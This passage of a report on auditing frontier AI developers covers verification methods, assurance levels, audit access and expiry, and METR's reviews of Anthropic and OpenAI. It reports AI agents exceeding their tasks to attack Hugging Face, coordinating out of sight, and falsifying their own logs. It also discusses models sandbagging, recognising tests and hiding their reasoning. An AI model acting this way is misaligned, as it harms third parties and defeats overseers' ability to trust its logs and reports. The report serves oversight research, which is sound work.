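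For Model M, the kind of test might be a bigger obstacle than the price. Its 600 attempts contain 60 million tokens, or about 14,600 pieces of 4,096 tokens. At Sable's rate for a 32-billion-parameter model, proving them all would take one GPU about 16 days and cost roughly $940. But each attempt is one continuous sequence about six times as long as the longest Solberg measured, and longer sequences cost more per token. A proof of the model's calculation also wouldn't cover the computers Model M was trying to break into. The auditor would need separate evidence that those computers worked properly and that the grading program read the results correctly.

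### The proof may concern a slightly different model

These proofs apply to the whole-number version of a model, which doesn't behave exactly like the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Its accuracy on a general-knowledge benchmark was 81.8%, compared with 83.2% for the original. A developer can avoid this mismatch by serving the whole-number version to customers, but must then accept the lower accuracy.

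Song tries to prove statements about the calculation that the company's servers actually perform. The developer commits to a record of the calculation, a random process selects some of its steps, and the proof covers those steps, allowing for rounding. At the default settings, an accepted proof establishes only that less than half of the calculation, measured by the amount of computation, was wrong. Lowering this limit to 10% would require sampling 2,073 steps instead of 315, and the proof would take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song's main demonstration uses a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

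Other sampling methods have worked on larger models. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves randomly selected layers of a model and works on models as large as Llama-2-70B, though the result for that model comes from a single run. Anchuri and colleagues reveal only a small part of the calculation they committed to, and an auditor can check that part in about 12 milliseconds. zkLLM, an older system that proves the entire calculation, needed 388 seconds to produce a proof for the same model. The faster method gives a weaker guarantee because it can miss an error in the part that isn't revealed.

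The table compares the main methods.

| Method | What it establishes | What it assumes | Measured cost | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments and logs | Nobody changed the file after the logged date | A secure hash function and a log that is the same for everyone | 5.8 milliseconds for one calculation by a model | 7 billion parameters |
| Attestation | This model and this test produced this result | A trustworthy chip maker and secure chips | About twice the cost of an ordinary processor; 48 times that of a GPU | 8 billion, compressed |
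| Statistical comparison | The answers are consistent with the claimed model | The auditor can run that model | Under $0.16 and two to eight GPU-minutes | 31 billion |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model produced this output | Sound cryptography and a whole-number version of the model | 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model | 400.7 billion |
| Computing accounts | The listed work explains the computing power used | A full list of chips and independent records | No published figure | Doesn't depend on model size |

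### A secure record can still mislead

A developer could use every method in the table and still have a bad test. In an earlier example, a technical fault made 90 of Model M's 200 tasks impossible. The fingerprints would still match, the hardware would still attest to the correct files and a proof of the score would still be valid. The same would be true if Model M recognised the test and deliberately did badly. Readers might even trust the result more because of the cryptography. Liang and colleagues similarly describe their own certificates as evidence about one property, not a broader guarantee of safety.

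Supporters of these methods can reply that a misleading record is easier to expose when the developer can't alter it. Once the developer has committed to the 200 tasks, it can't quietly replace the 90 impossible ones after a critic finds the fault. An auditor can also prove which tasks, model and grades the developer recorded, and when. An auditor who doesn't have to worry about altered files has more time to examine whether the tasks resemble real attacks.

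The reply is convincing as long as the audit report never cites the score's authenticity as evidence that the test was good.

An auditor who can run Model M and read its logs would get most of the benefit from the least demanding methods: commitments before the first run, a numbered entry for every run, a separate account for the testing chips, 79 regraded failures and a rerun. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful when the auditor may not handle the weights, or when people who don't trust the auditor want to check the result themselves. Even together, these methods fall short of the highest level of audit proposed by Brundage and colleagues. That level would have to rule out material deception by the company, and Brundage and colleagues considered it infeasible in January 2026.

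## How much confidence does each level of audit give, and for how long?

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and considered the highest infeasible. At each higher level, the auditor sees more, stays longer and relies less on the company's unverified claims. The level describes only the checking, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

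### From a few weeks of testing to continuous verification

The levels differ partly in the auditor's access to the model. An auditor with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access covers all of them, including the weights.

| Level | Duration | Access to the model | Rough cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
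|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, for every model | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | White-box, plus inspection of the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

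Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures loose estimates with very high uncertainty. Their dates for the top two levels also depend on significant investment beginning soon.

At AAL-1, the auditor tests one system through an API, which programmers use to send requests to a model. The auditor runs private tests, tries to get around the safeguards, reads a few internal documents and interviews key staff. Some professions would not call this an audit. A typical conclusion is that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. AAL-1 can catch a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, but not one that takes skill to bring out. It also can't catch anything the company hides, because the auditor accepts most of the company's statements.

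Auditors commonly rely on company statements. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, it asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist" to confirm assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. Over several months, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, uses the model's internals to look for deliberate underperformance, and checks that customers get the audited model. The auditor also compares the company's written rules with its decision records and staff accounts. A typical conclusion is that the auditor reproduced the company's results and that the company followed its release rule. Such an audit can expose carelessness and cherry-picked scores, but it could still miss a hidden training run or a sophisticated fraud.

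AAL-3 covers the whole company. The auditor may examine any system or decision, follows major training runs and releases as they happen, and has continuous access to internal messages about safety. The auditor might conclude from the company's computing accounts that there were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. Most concealment would fail unless the company tampered with the monitoring equipment or colluded with others.

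AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat whenever it can, such as two governments that have signed an AI treaty. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, take apart sample chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They could detect even fairly small hidden training runs, but could still miss a method of evasion that nobody had thought of or an unknown flaw in the cryptography.

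Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

### How the forecasts compare with December 2026

AAL-1 is achievable, since outside testing through an API is now common. METR published three reviews of Anthropic's and OpenAI's work between 20 October and 5 November 2026.

Some outsiders have had much deeper access, but only briefly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two cases in which evaluators worked inside a frontier developer with access close to an employee's. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into another company's computers, but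 they could not query the model involved.

In these assessments, the access to staff and internal systems resembled AAL-3 in some respects, but the duration and scope were closer to AAL-1.

AAL-2 was forecast to arrive by the middle of 2026. Most of its parts now exist separately, but no published audit seems to combine them. The forecast depended on companies and auditors agreeing on standard methods, and they have made slow progress. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals. Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

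Secure testing has advanced since January, when developers had tried OpenMined's software for confidential tests only on small models that were not in commercial use. In August, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage leads, used the software to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the test prompts or the responses. Google DeepMind (2026) presents this as ending the need to choose between revealing the test questions and revealing the weights.

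MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes several limits of the pilot. The model was small enough to run on one GPU, AVERI could not inspect all the code, and Google's own services signed and verified the evidence about what the hardware was running. Nobody published a score. Based on Nvidia's measurements, the encryption should add less than 5% to the computing cost, so most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

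The pilot made black-box testing more secure, which helps at every level. But it did not give AVERI white-box access, so it doesn't replace the deeper access that AAL-3 requires.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive committed to an ongoing arrangement, which could provide the continuity that AAL-3 needs. But an AAL-3 auditor must also be free to examine anything and must have reliable accounts of the company's computing power, and no developer seems to have offered both. The audit also lasts several years, so one that started in early 2027 would take a long time to deliver its full benefit.

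### How much access does an auditor need?

The four levels are based on the assumption that auditors need more access to reach more confident conclusions. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this with three simulated audits. In each one, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it had, and the probe's size, which they used to represent the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

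The audits had different goals:

- **Bias:** estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, using 1,650 small classifiers.
- **Manipulation:** detect when a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input, using 1,500 small classifiers.
- **Lies:** detect when a language model's reply is a lie, using four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

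Goyal and colleagues measured the bias audit by the size of its error. For the other two, they used AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a random dishonest response a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Audit | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of more computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
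| Manipulation | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Lies | Score rises by 0.13 with one internal layer, and by 0.01 or less with each further layer | Score rises by 0.17 without internal layers and 0.06 with them | Score rises by at most 0.035 with the most data |

In the bias audit, data and computing power could replace access. A large probe with 100 queries was already accurate when it saw only the model's predictions, which makes sense because the bias gap is an average of those predictions.

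In the manipulation audit, a probe with access only to the predictions did no better than guessing, however much data or computing power it had.

Lie detection fell in between. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, the average score was 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 for a probe with 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the score reached 0.98. Results also differed by model, and on Mistral's model more data could make up for the missing layers.

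The lie detectors did much worse on new kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 on the kind they were trained on to 0.67 on others. On one kind, where a model changed its answer to a multiple-choice question under pressure, they did no better than guessing. For probes with access to internal layers, extra transcripts made performance on new lies slightly worse on average, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the lies in their training data.

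The hypothetical Model M raises both sorts of question. Its score on cyberattack tasks is an average of its results, so data should matter more than access. Suppose an auditor runs 60 private tasks and Model M solves seven. The 95% Wilson interval is 6% to 22%, which includes the 20% threshold. If the auditor runs 120 tasks and the model solves 14, the interval narrows to 7% to 19%, which is entirely below the threshold. The auditor then has stronger evidence that the model's score is below 20%, without any more access to its internals.

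Checking whether Model M failed some tasks on purpose is closer to the lie-detection problem, so access to its internals would probably help. But to train a detector, the auditor would need known examples of deliberate failure. If those examples came from telling the model to fail, the detector might not recognise cases where the model failed on purpose without being told to.

### The case that black-box access is insufficient

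Goyal and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Casper and others, which argues that black-box access is not enough for rigorous audits. They also describe an experiment in which teams tried to find a hidden objective in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team limited to an API did not.

These findings are consistent with the simulated audits. Repeated testing shows how a model behaves under the conditions the auditor tries. To estimate the most the model could do, an auditor may need to remove its safeguards or train it further, and none of the simulations covered that. Most of the audited models were also tiny, and a better probe might have achieved more with the same resources.

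A law or standard should therefore set the auditor's level of access according to the claim being audited. An auditor who only has to confirm Model M's score may need more tasks, while one who has to rule out deliberate underperformance probably needs access to the model's internals. Requiring "grey-box access" for both could give more access than is needed to confirm the score, but too little to explain the failures.

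### A true finding about the wrong model

Auditors with deep access to one model can still make abstraction errors, such as treating a finding about the flagship product as a finding about the whole company. A frontier developer typically has many models at once, including unfinished versions, research models, previews for partners and versions adapted for particular customers. Auditors can easily examine the best-documented models instead of the most dangerous ones.

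METR's review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it did not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. In the August report, according to thezvi, an unreleased model called "Model 2" scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. An audit limited to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 would have missed the highest score.

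Suppose Model M's developer also has an unreleased model, M-2, that solves 70 of the 200 tasks and that its engineers use without filters. An auditor could examine M-1.0 thoroughly and report its score correctly, and customers and insurers could still wrongly conclude that the developer has no model above the threshold.

The remedy is to audit the company as a whole. In a November progress report, METR (2025) planned regular assessments of the risk from each AI company "as an entity", not from a single model. Such audits take longer and require more access, so company-wide conclusions carry little weight at AAL-1.

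### How quickly findings expire

Even an audit of the right model describes it only at the time of the test. Later changes to the system around the model, which Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift", can make the finding out of date. These changes include looser filters, extra tools, new instructions, and rules that send some requests to another model.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how well audit results lasted. Language models decided whether and how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

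A year after the 2025 audit, providers had retired two of the four models and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini had used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its pattern of bias on identical prompts had changed significantly. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

The preference appeared in every model in every round, so the general finding held over the year, but the number did not. A claim like Model M's needs the number to hold, because it depends on the distance between a score and a threshold.

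Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and gave less than they promised in both cases Facchini could check. New York City, by comparison, lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Facchini recommends that changes to the model trigger new audits and that every response identify the version that produced it.

For the fourth model, the cause of the change is uncertain because Facchini had not recorded which version the provider's servers reported in 2025. An auditor inside the company could determine the cause by comparing fingerprints of the weights.

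A finding can also expire even if the company changes nothing. If hackers publish better software for directing AI agents, Model M may solve tasks it failed during the audit. Publication delays also use up part of a finding's useful life. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, a gap that thezvi thinks would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

### Conditions, triggers and automatic lapse

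Auditors should state the conditions under which their conclusions hold. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which the auditor lists these conditions and the certificate loses its status when one changes materially. Slow-moving matters such as safety culture would be reviewed once or twice a year. Releases, training runs and incidents would trigger their own reviews, and software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour. Charnock and colleagues similarly recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes.

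For Model M's score, the conditions might look like this. All the entries are invented.

| Condition | What would end it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are those of M-1.0 | Any further training | The conclusion doesn't apply to the new version until the auditor tests it |
| Users have no more tools or time than in the test | A new tool, or runs longer than four hours | The auditor repeats the test within 14 days or the conclusion lapses |
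| No known method gets much more out of the model | Outsiders publish a better method | The auditor tries the method on Model M |
| No serious incident contradicts the score | Someone uses Model M in a major cyberattack | The auditor suspends the conclusion and investigates |
| The conclusion is less than six months old | The date passes | The conclusion lapses |

A change to the content filters isn't on the list because the developer ran the test with those filters off. Such a change would still end the separate claim that the safeguards work.

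Regular small tests can detect changes, but they miss many. Suppose the auditor runs 50 tasks each month and investigates if Model M solves at least 10. If the model's true success rate rose from 12% to 20%, a single monthly test would trigger an investigation only about 56% of the time. If the rate had stayed at 12%, the test would still give a false alarm about 7% of the time. With 200 tasks and a threshold of 33 successes, the auditor would detect the rise about 91% of the time, with false alarms about 4% of the time. These figures treat each task as an independent draw.

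There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit. If the trigger is too sensitive, auditors will spend their time on harmless updates. But a developer could get past a loose trigger by making many small changes that together matter a great deal, without triggering an audit. The auditor should therefore compare each version with the originally audited version as well as with the one just before it.

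If an audit result lapses automatically after a major change, any delay in re-auditing hurts the developer, who can no longer advertise the old result. This also gives the developer a reason to describe a major change as minor, so the auditor needs a way to detect changes without waiting for the developer to report them.

### What Model M's auditor could conclude

The following conclusions are invented, but they match what each level can support.

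| Level | A proper conclusion | What a reader should not infer |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | "In four weeks of testing, M-1.0 solved 14 of our 120 private tasks. We found no evidence that it exceeds the 20% threshold." | That the model was trying its best, or that customers get the same version |
| AAL-2 | "We repeated the developer's test, and M-1.0 solved 27 of the 200 tasks. Customers get this version, and the developer followed its release rule." | That the developer has no more capable model |
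| AAL-3 | "No model that the developer uses or sells reaches the threshold. Its computing records show no undisclosed training run above the agreed size." | That nobody could have tampered with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | "These findings hold even if the developer tried to deceive us by any method we know of." | That 20% is a safe limit |

The warning about the 20% limit applies at every level, because more checking only makes the score more reliable.

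### Will readers mistake a level for a grade?

Many readers will probably mistake "AAL-3" for a good mark. The Common Criteria levels for security products can also be misread this way. A company could also advertise its level and leave out an unfavourable finding. The public summary should therefore always give the level, result, scope and expiry date together.

A single level can also hide a weak part of the audit. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades audits on three separate scales and argues that the overall assurance can't exceed the lowest of the three, because someone seeking an undeserved pass only needs to exploit one weakness. Averaging the three would overstate the assurance. By this reasoning, a six-day audit would still count as low-level, even with employee-like access.

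The rule works only if equal grades on different scales mean roughly the same thing, which is hard to establish. Publishing all the grades, not just the lowest, would let readers judge for themselves.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a different rating scheme, in which the lowest of four ratings means that the auditor had inadequate access. A company that blocks access to one stage of its work gets the lowest rating overall, so it can't avoid a bad result by refusing to cooperate. The drawback is that a single rating covers both access and performance, which the AALs keep separate.

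Clear labels can't fix an audit that examines the wrong things. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than the public. But without levels, companies could call both a three-week test and a three-year investigation "audited", and readers would be more likely to trust the wrong one. The levels are worth having if the auditor, rather than the company, writes the sentence explaining them.

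### Who can afford a high level?

A $600,000 AAL-1 audit would cost 0.12% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold that the American state laws set for large developers. For a start-up with $5 million in revenue, it would cost 12%. Much of the expense is fixed, because even a small developer needs legal agreements and secure access for the auditor. High requirements could therefore protect the largest developers from competition.

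Short audits may also save less money than they appear to. If a company released six new versions a year and each needed a new AAL-1 audit, the audits would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year. That is close to the estimated cost of continuous oversight, which would give much more confidence.

Exempting small companies altogether would be risky, because a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks is just as dangerous if a small company made it. The required audit level should depend mainly on what the model can do. Regulators could reduce the cost in other ways, such as through standard contracts, which Charnock and colleagues suggest, or shared private test sets. The simulated audits suggest that a small developer could sometimes offer more queries instead of costly access to internals, if the claim is about an average score and not about whether the model is hiding something.

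## What have the first outside reviews of AI companies' claims shown?

The non-profit METR led three reviews that relied heavily on non-public information. In 2025 it examined Anthropic's written argument that its models were unlikely to commit serious sabotage. In 2026 it measured how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and investigated OpenAI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

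### A checklist answer that changed

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed sabotage risk in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. This is the risk that a model with the wrong goals would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. They argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

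A small METR team received a draft of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on 20 August and published its findings ten weeks later in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The team read the unredacted report, an internal critique of it and some of the underlying evidence, then sent Anthropic follow-up questions. It judged the model's abilities partly from tests it had run earlier for other purposes.

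One of the follow-up questions exposed an error. Several items on the assurance checklist that Anthropic completed for METR concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to keep the intentions and stop writing about them. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

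METR had less success with other checks. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier version of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor. One of the remaining significant issues was that Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests without mentioning them in its reasoning. METR also found the claim about hiding reasoning imprecise, because Anthropic had not specified how complex a "complex" task was. It suggested defining complexity by the length of the task.

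Anthropic withheld details of how it trains its models, filters training data and compares one generation of models with the next. METR considered these redactions reasonable on balance. The checklist questions are public, but METR could not publish the answers.

METR reviewed two more Anthropic reports in spring 2026, and Anthropic prepared revisions to both. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion of the section on automated research but found that the evidence did not adequately support it.

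### Just below two, or about two?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also covers how much AI speeds up the company's own research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR was able to read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the speed-up might plausibly exceed two overall.

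METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was "less than two", which would fit 1.3 equally well. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed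 from current ones.

METR also made its own estimate of the acceleration, which Bot Mutiny summarises in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training computing power, staff numbers and AI use. However, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

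METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

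The public can't examine much of the other evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the reviewers could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

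METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might therefore have interpreted it differently, but no one outside the two organisations can see it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is implying that the unpublished case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the report could not have been released otherwise.

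Not all METR reviews are this thorough. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another section of the same August report. They describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

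### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation started with an incident instead of a claim. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cyberattack tasks attacked Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

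OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the design of the test contributed (a question OpenAI asked them to add)

The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some also researched ways to falsify their own logs.

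At first, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. To test the new set, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the set included transcripts from the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages.

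A sample of 100 messages can still miss small gaps. If agents missing from the transcripts had sent 1% of the messages, the sample would include none of theirs about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. More than 7% contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, although every case the investigators found was small and obvious.

Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators used AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. The agents used about $400,000 of free credits, which is within the estimated cost of an entire AAL-1 audit. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident, so using it created what accountants call a self-review threat. The analysis agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The investigators also could not rule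 out that the analysis agents had lied.

The investigators could not query the main model involved, so they could study what it had done but not test how it would behave in other conditions. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited the public version to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, nothing important to their conclusions was missing.

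OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers more than the outside investigation did, including the agents' activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's initial response. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded both subjects and the planned fixes, and they did not see the report before publication. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring of agents' reasoning, tools and actions, but the six-day investigation provides no evidence about that claim.

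No law seems to have required OpenAI to report the incident. Goyal and colleagues note that it did not meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

### Comparing the three reviews

The table compares the reviews with the five conditions for an auditable report. None of the reviewers assigned an assurance level, so the levels here are inferred from the access and methods they describe. Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of practice in January 2026, which implies that the 2025 review was no higher than AAL-1.

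| | Sabotage risk, 2025 | Research speed, 2026 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise claim | Partly; "complex" was vague | Mostly; the speed-up was below two | No claim to check, only seven questions |
| Agreed criteria | METR's own | No shared method of measuring the speed-up | None beyond the questions |
| Retained evidence | Enough to correct one answer | Extensive internal data | Most logs, some incomplete or falsified |
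| Access | Documents, written answers, one structured interview | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Unredacted logs and nine OpenAI researchers, but not the main model |
| Competent, independent checker | Specialists; Anthropic reviewed the text before publication | Specialists; Anthropic could redact | Specialists; OpenAI could redact |
| Closest assurance level | AAL-1 | AAL-1, with some AAL-2 evidence | AAL-1, but much shorter |

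The research-speed review is the closest to AAL-2, because METR worked from internal data instead of relying mainly on the company's statements. But AAL-2 also requires deeper access to the models. The level also describes only what METR could see. Because of the redactions, everyone else has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

### What would a standard report have changed?

A standard report would have helped most with the August claim about research speed. If the rules had required a central estimate and a range, Anthropic could not have published only whether its estimate was above or below two. A rule requiring the same estimate in the public and private versions would have had a similar effect.

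The standard would also need to specify whether "speed-up" means the total acceleration or only the part due to AI. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the overall pace has doubled, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.8, so a claim of "less than two" could be true of AI's contribution even though the total is two.

If the 2025 report had included a required field on chain-of-thought training, Anthropic might have found its mistake before METR asked. METR also wanted the company to identify which evidence would change its conclusion if that evidence turned out differently. In Model M's record, this information goes in the row on what would overturn the claim.

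After the Hugging Face incident, better records would have helped more than a better report. The transcripts didn't show when each action happened, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. OpenAI also didn't copy the agents' messages until 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of its systems to alter the messages fairly easily. The investigators thought material changes unlikely but could not rule them out. A standard could require developers to keep timed logs where the agents can't reach them, and set a minimum list of questions for investigations to cover, including questions about the company's own response.

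METR has begun to standardise how it discloses redactions, though no reporting format would have settled what Anthropic could redact in November. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, its pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has almost the same statement about redactions as the Hugging Face report. So readers can compare what different companies withheld, at least roughly.

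### Why companies limit access

Anthropic attributed its 2025 redactions to the risk of misuse and the need to protect commercially sensitive information. In November 2026 it said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI limited quotations to protect its intellectual property. It said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Access to a model can itself reveal secrets. Goyal and colleagues point out that even an ordinary API lets outsiders extract training data or train an imitation of the model.

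Anthropic's concern about accelerating others is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to do AI-driven research could add to any danger it poses. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell how much each motive mattered. The concern is a much weaker reason to withhold the evidence from a regulator or a second confidential reviewer than from the public. A second reading would be valuable, since METR reports that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret the evidence.

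Reviewers who depend on a company's invitation may also hold back. The Hugging Face investigators wrote that they knew their report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their substantive conclusions. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to these reviews, so an auditor might find something different at a company that had refused.

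## Who should audit, who should pay, and who controls what is published?

METR worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI because both companies agreed to it, and either could have picked someone else. Many auditors also need money from the companies they audit. Under Illinois's SB 315, a developer will choose and pay its own auditor and can hire a different firm the following year.

Suppose the developer of the invented Model M pays its auditor $1 million a year. The auditor finds that the model's true score is above the 20% threshold and expects that reporting this would create a 50% chance of losing the next three years' fees. Reporting honestly would then cost the auditor an expected $1.5 million. If someone re-checked one audit in five, the penalty for a false report would have to exceed $7.5 million to outweigh that cost. If the developer had no say in who audits it, the auditor would not risk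 losing fees by reporting honestly, and a much smaller penalty might be enough.

This conflict of interest can matter even if nobody lies, because companies can choose the firm with the least demanding methods, and a firm that interprets ambiguous evidence in its clients' favor will tend to keep them.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, where the state makes the most polluting plants submit a yearly audit by a private firm. The plants used to choose and pay these firms themselves. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. The control group kept the old system, and the other group got four changes:

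- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of a proper inspection.
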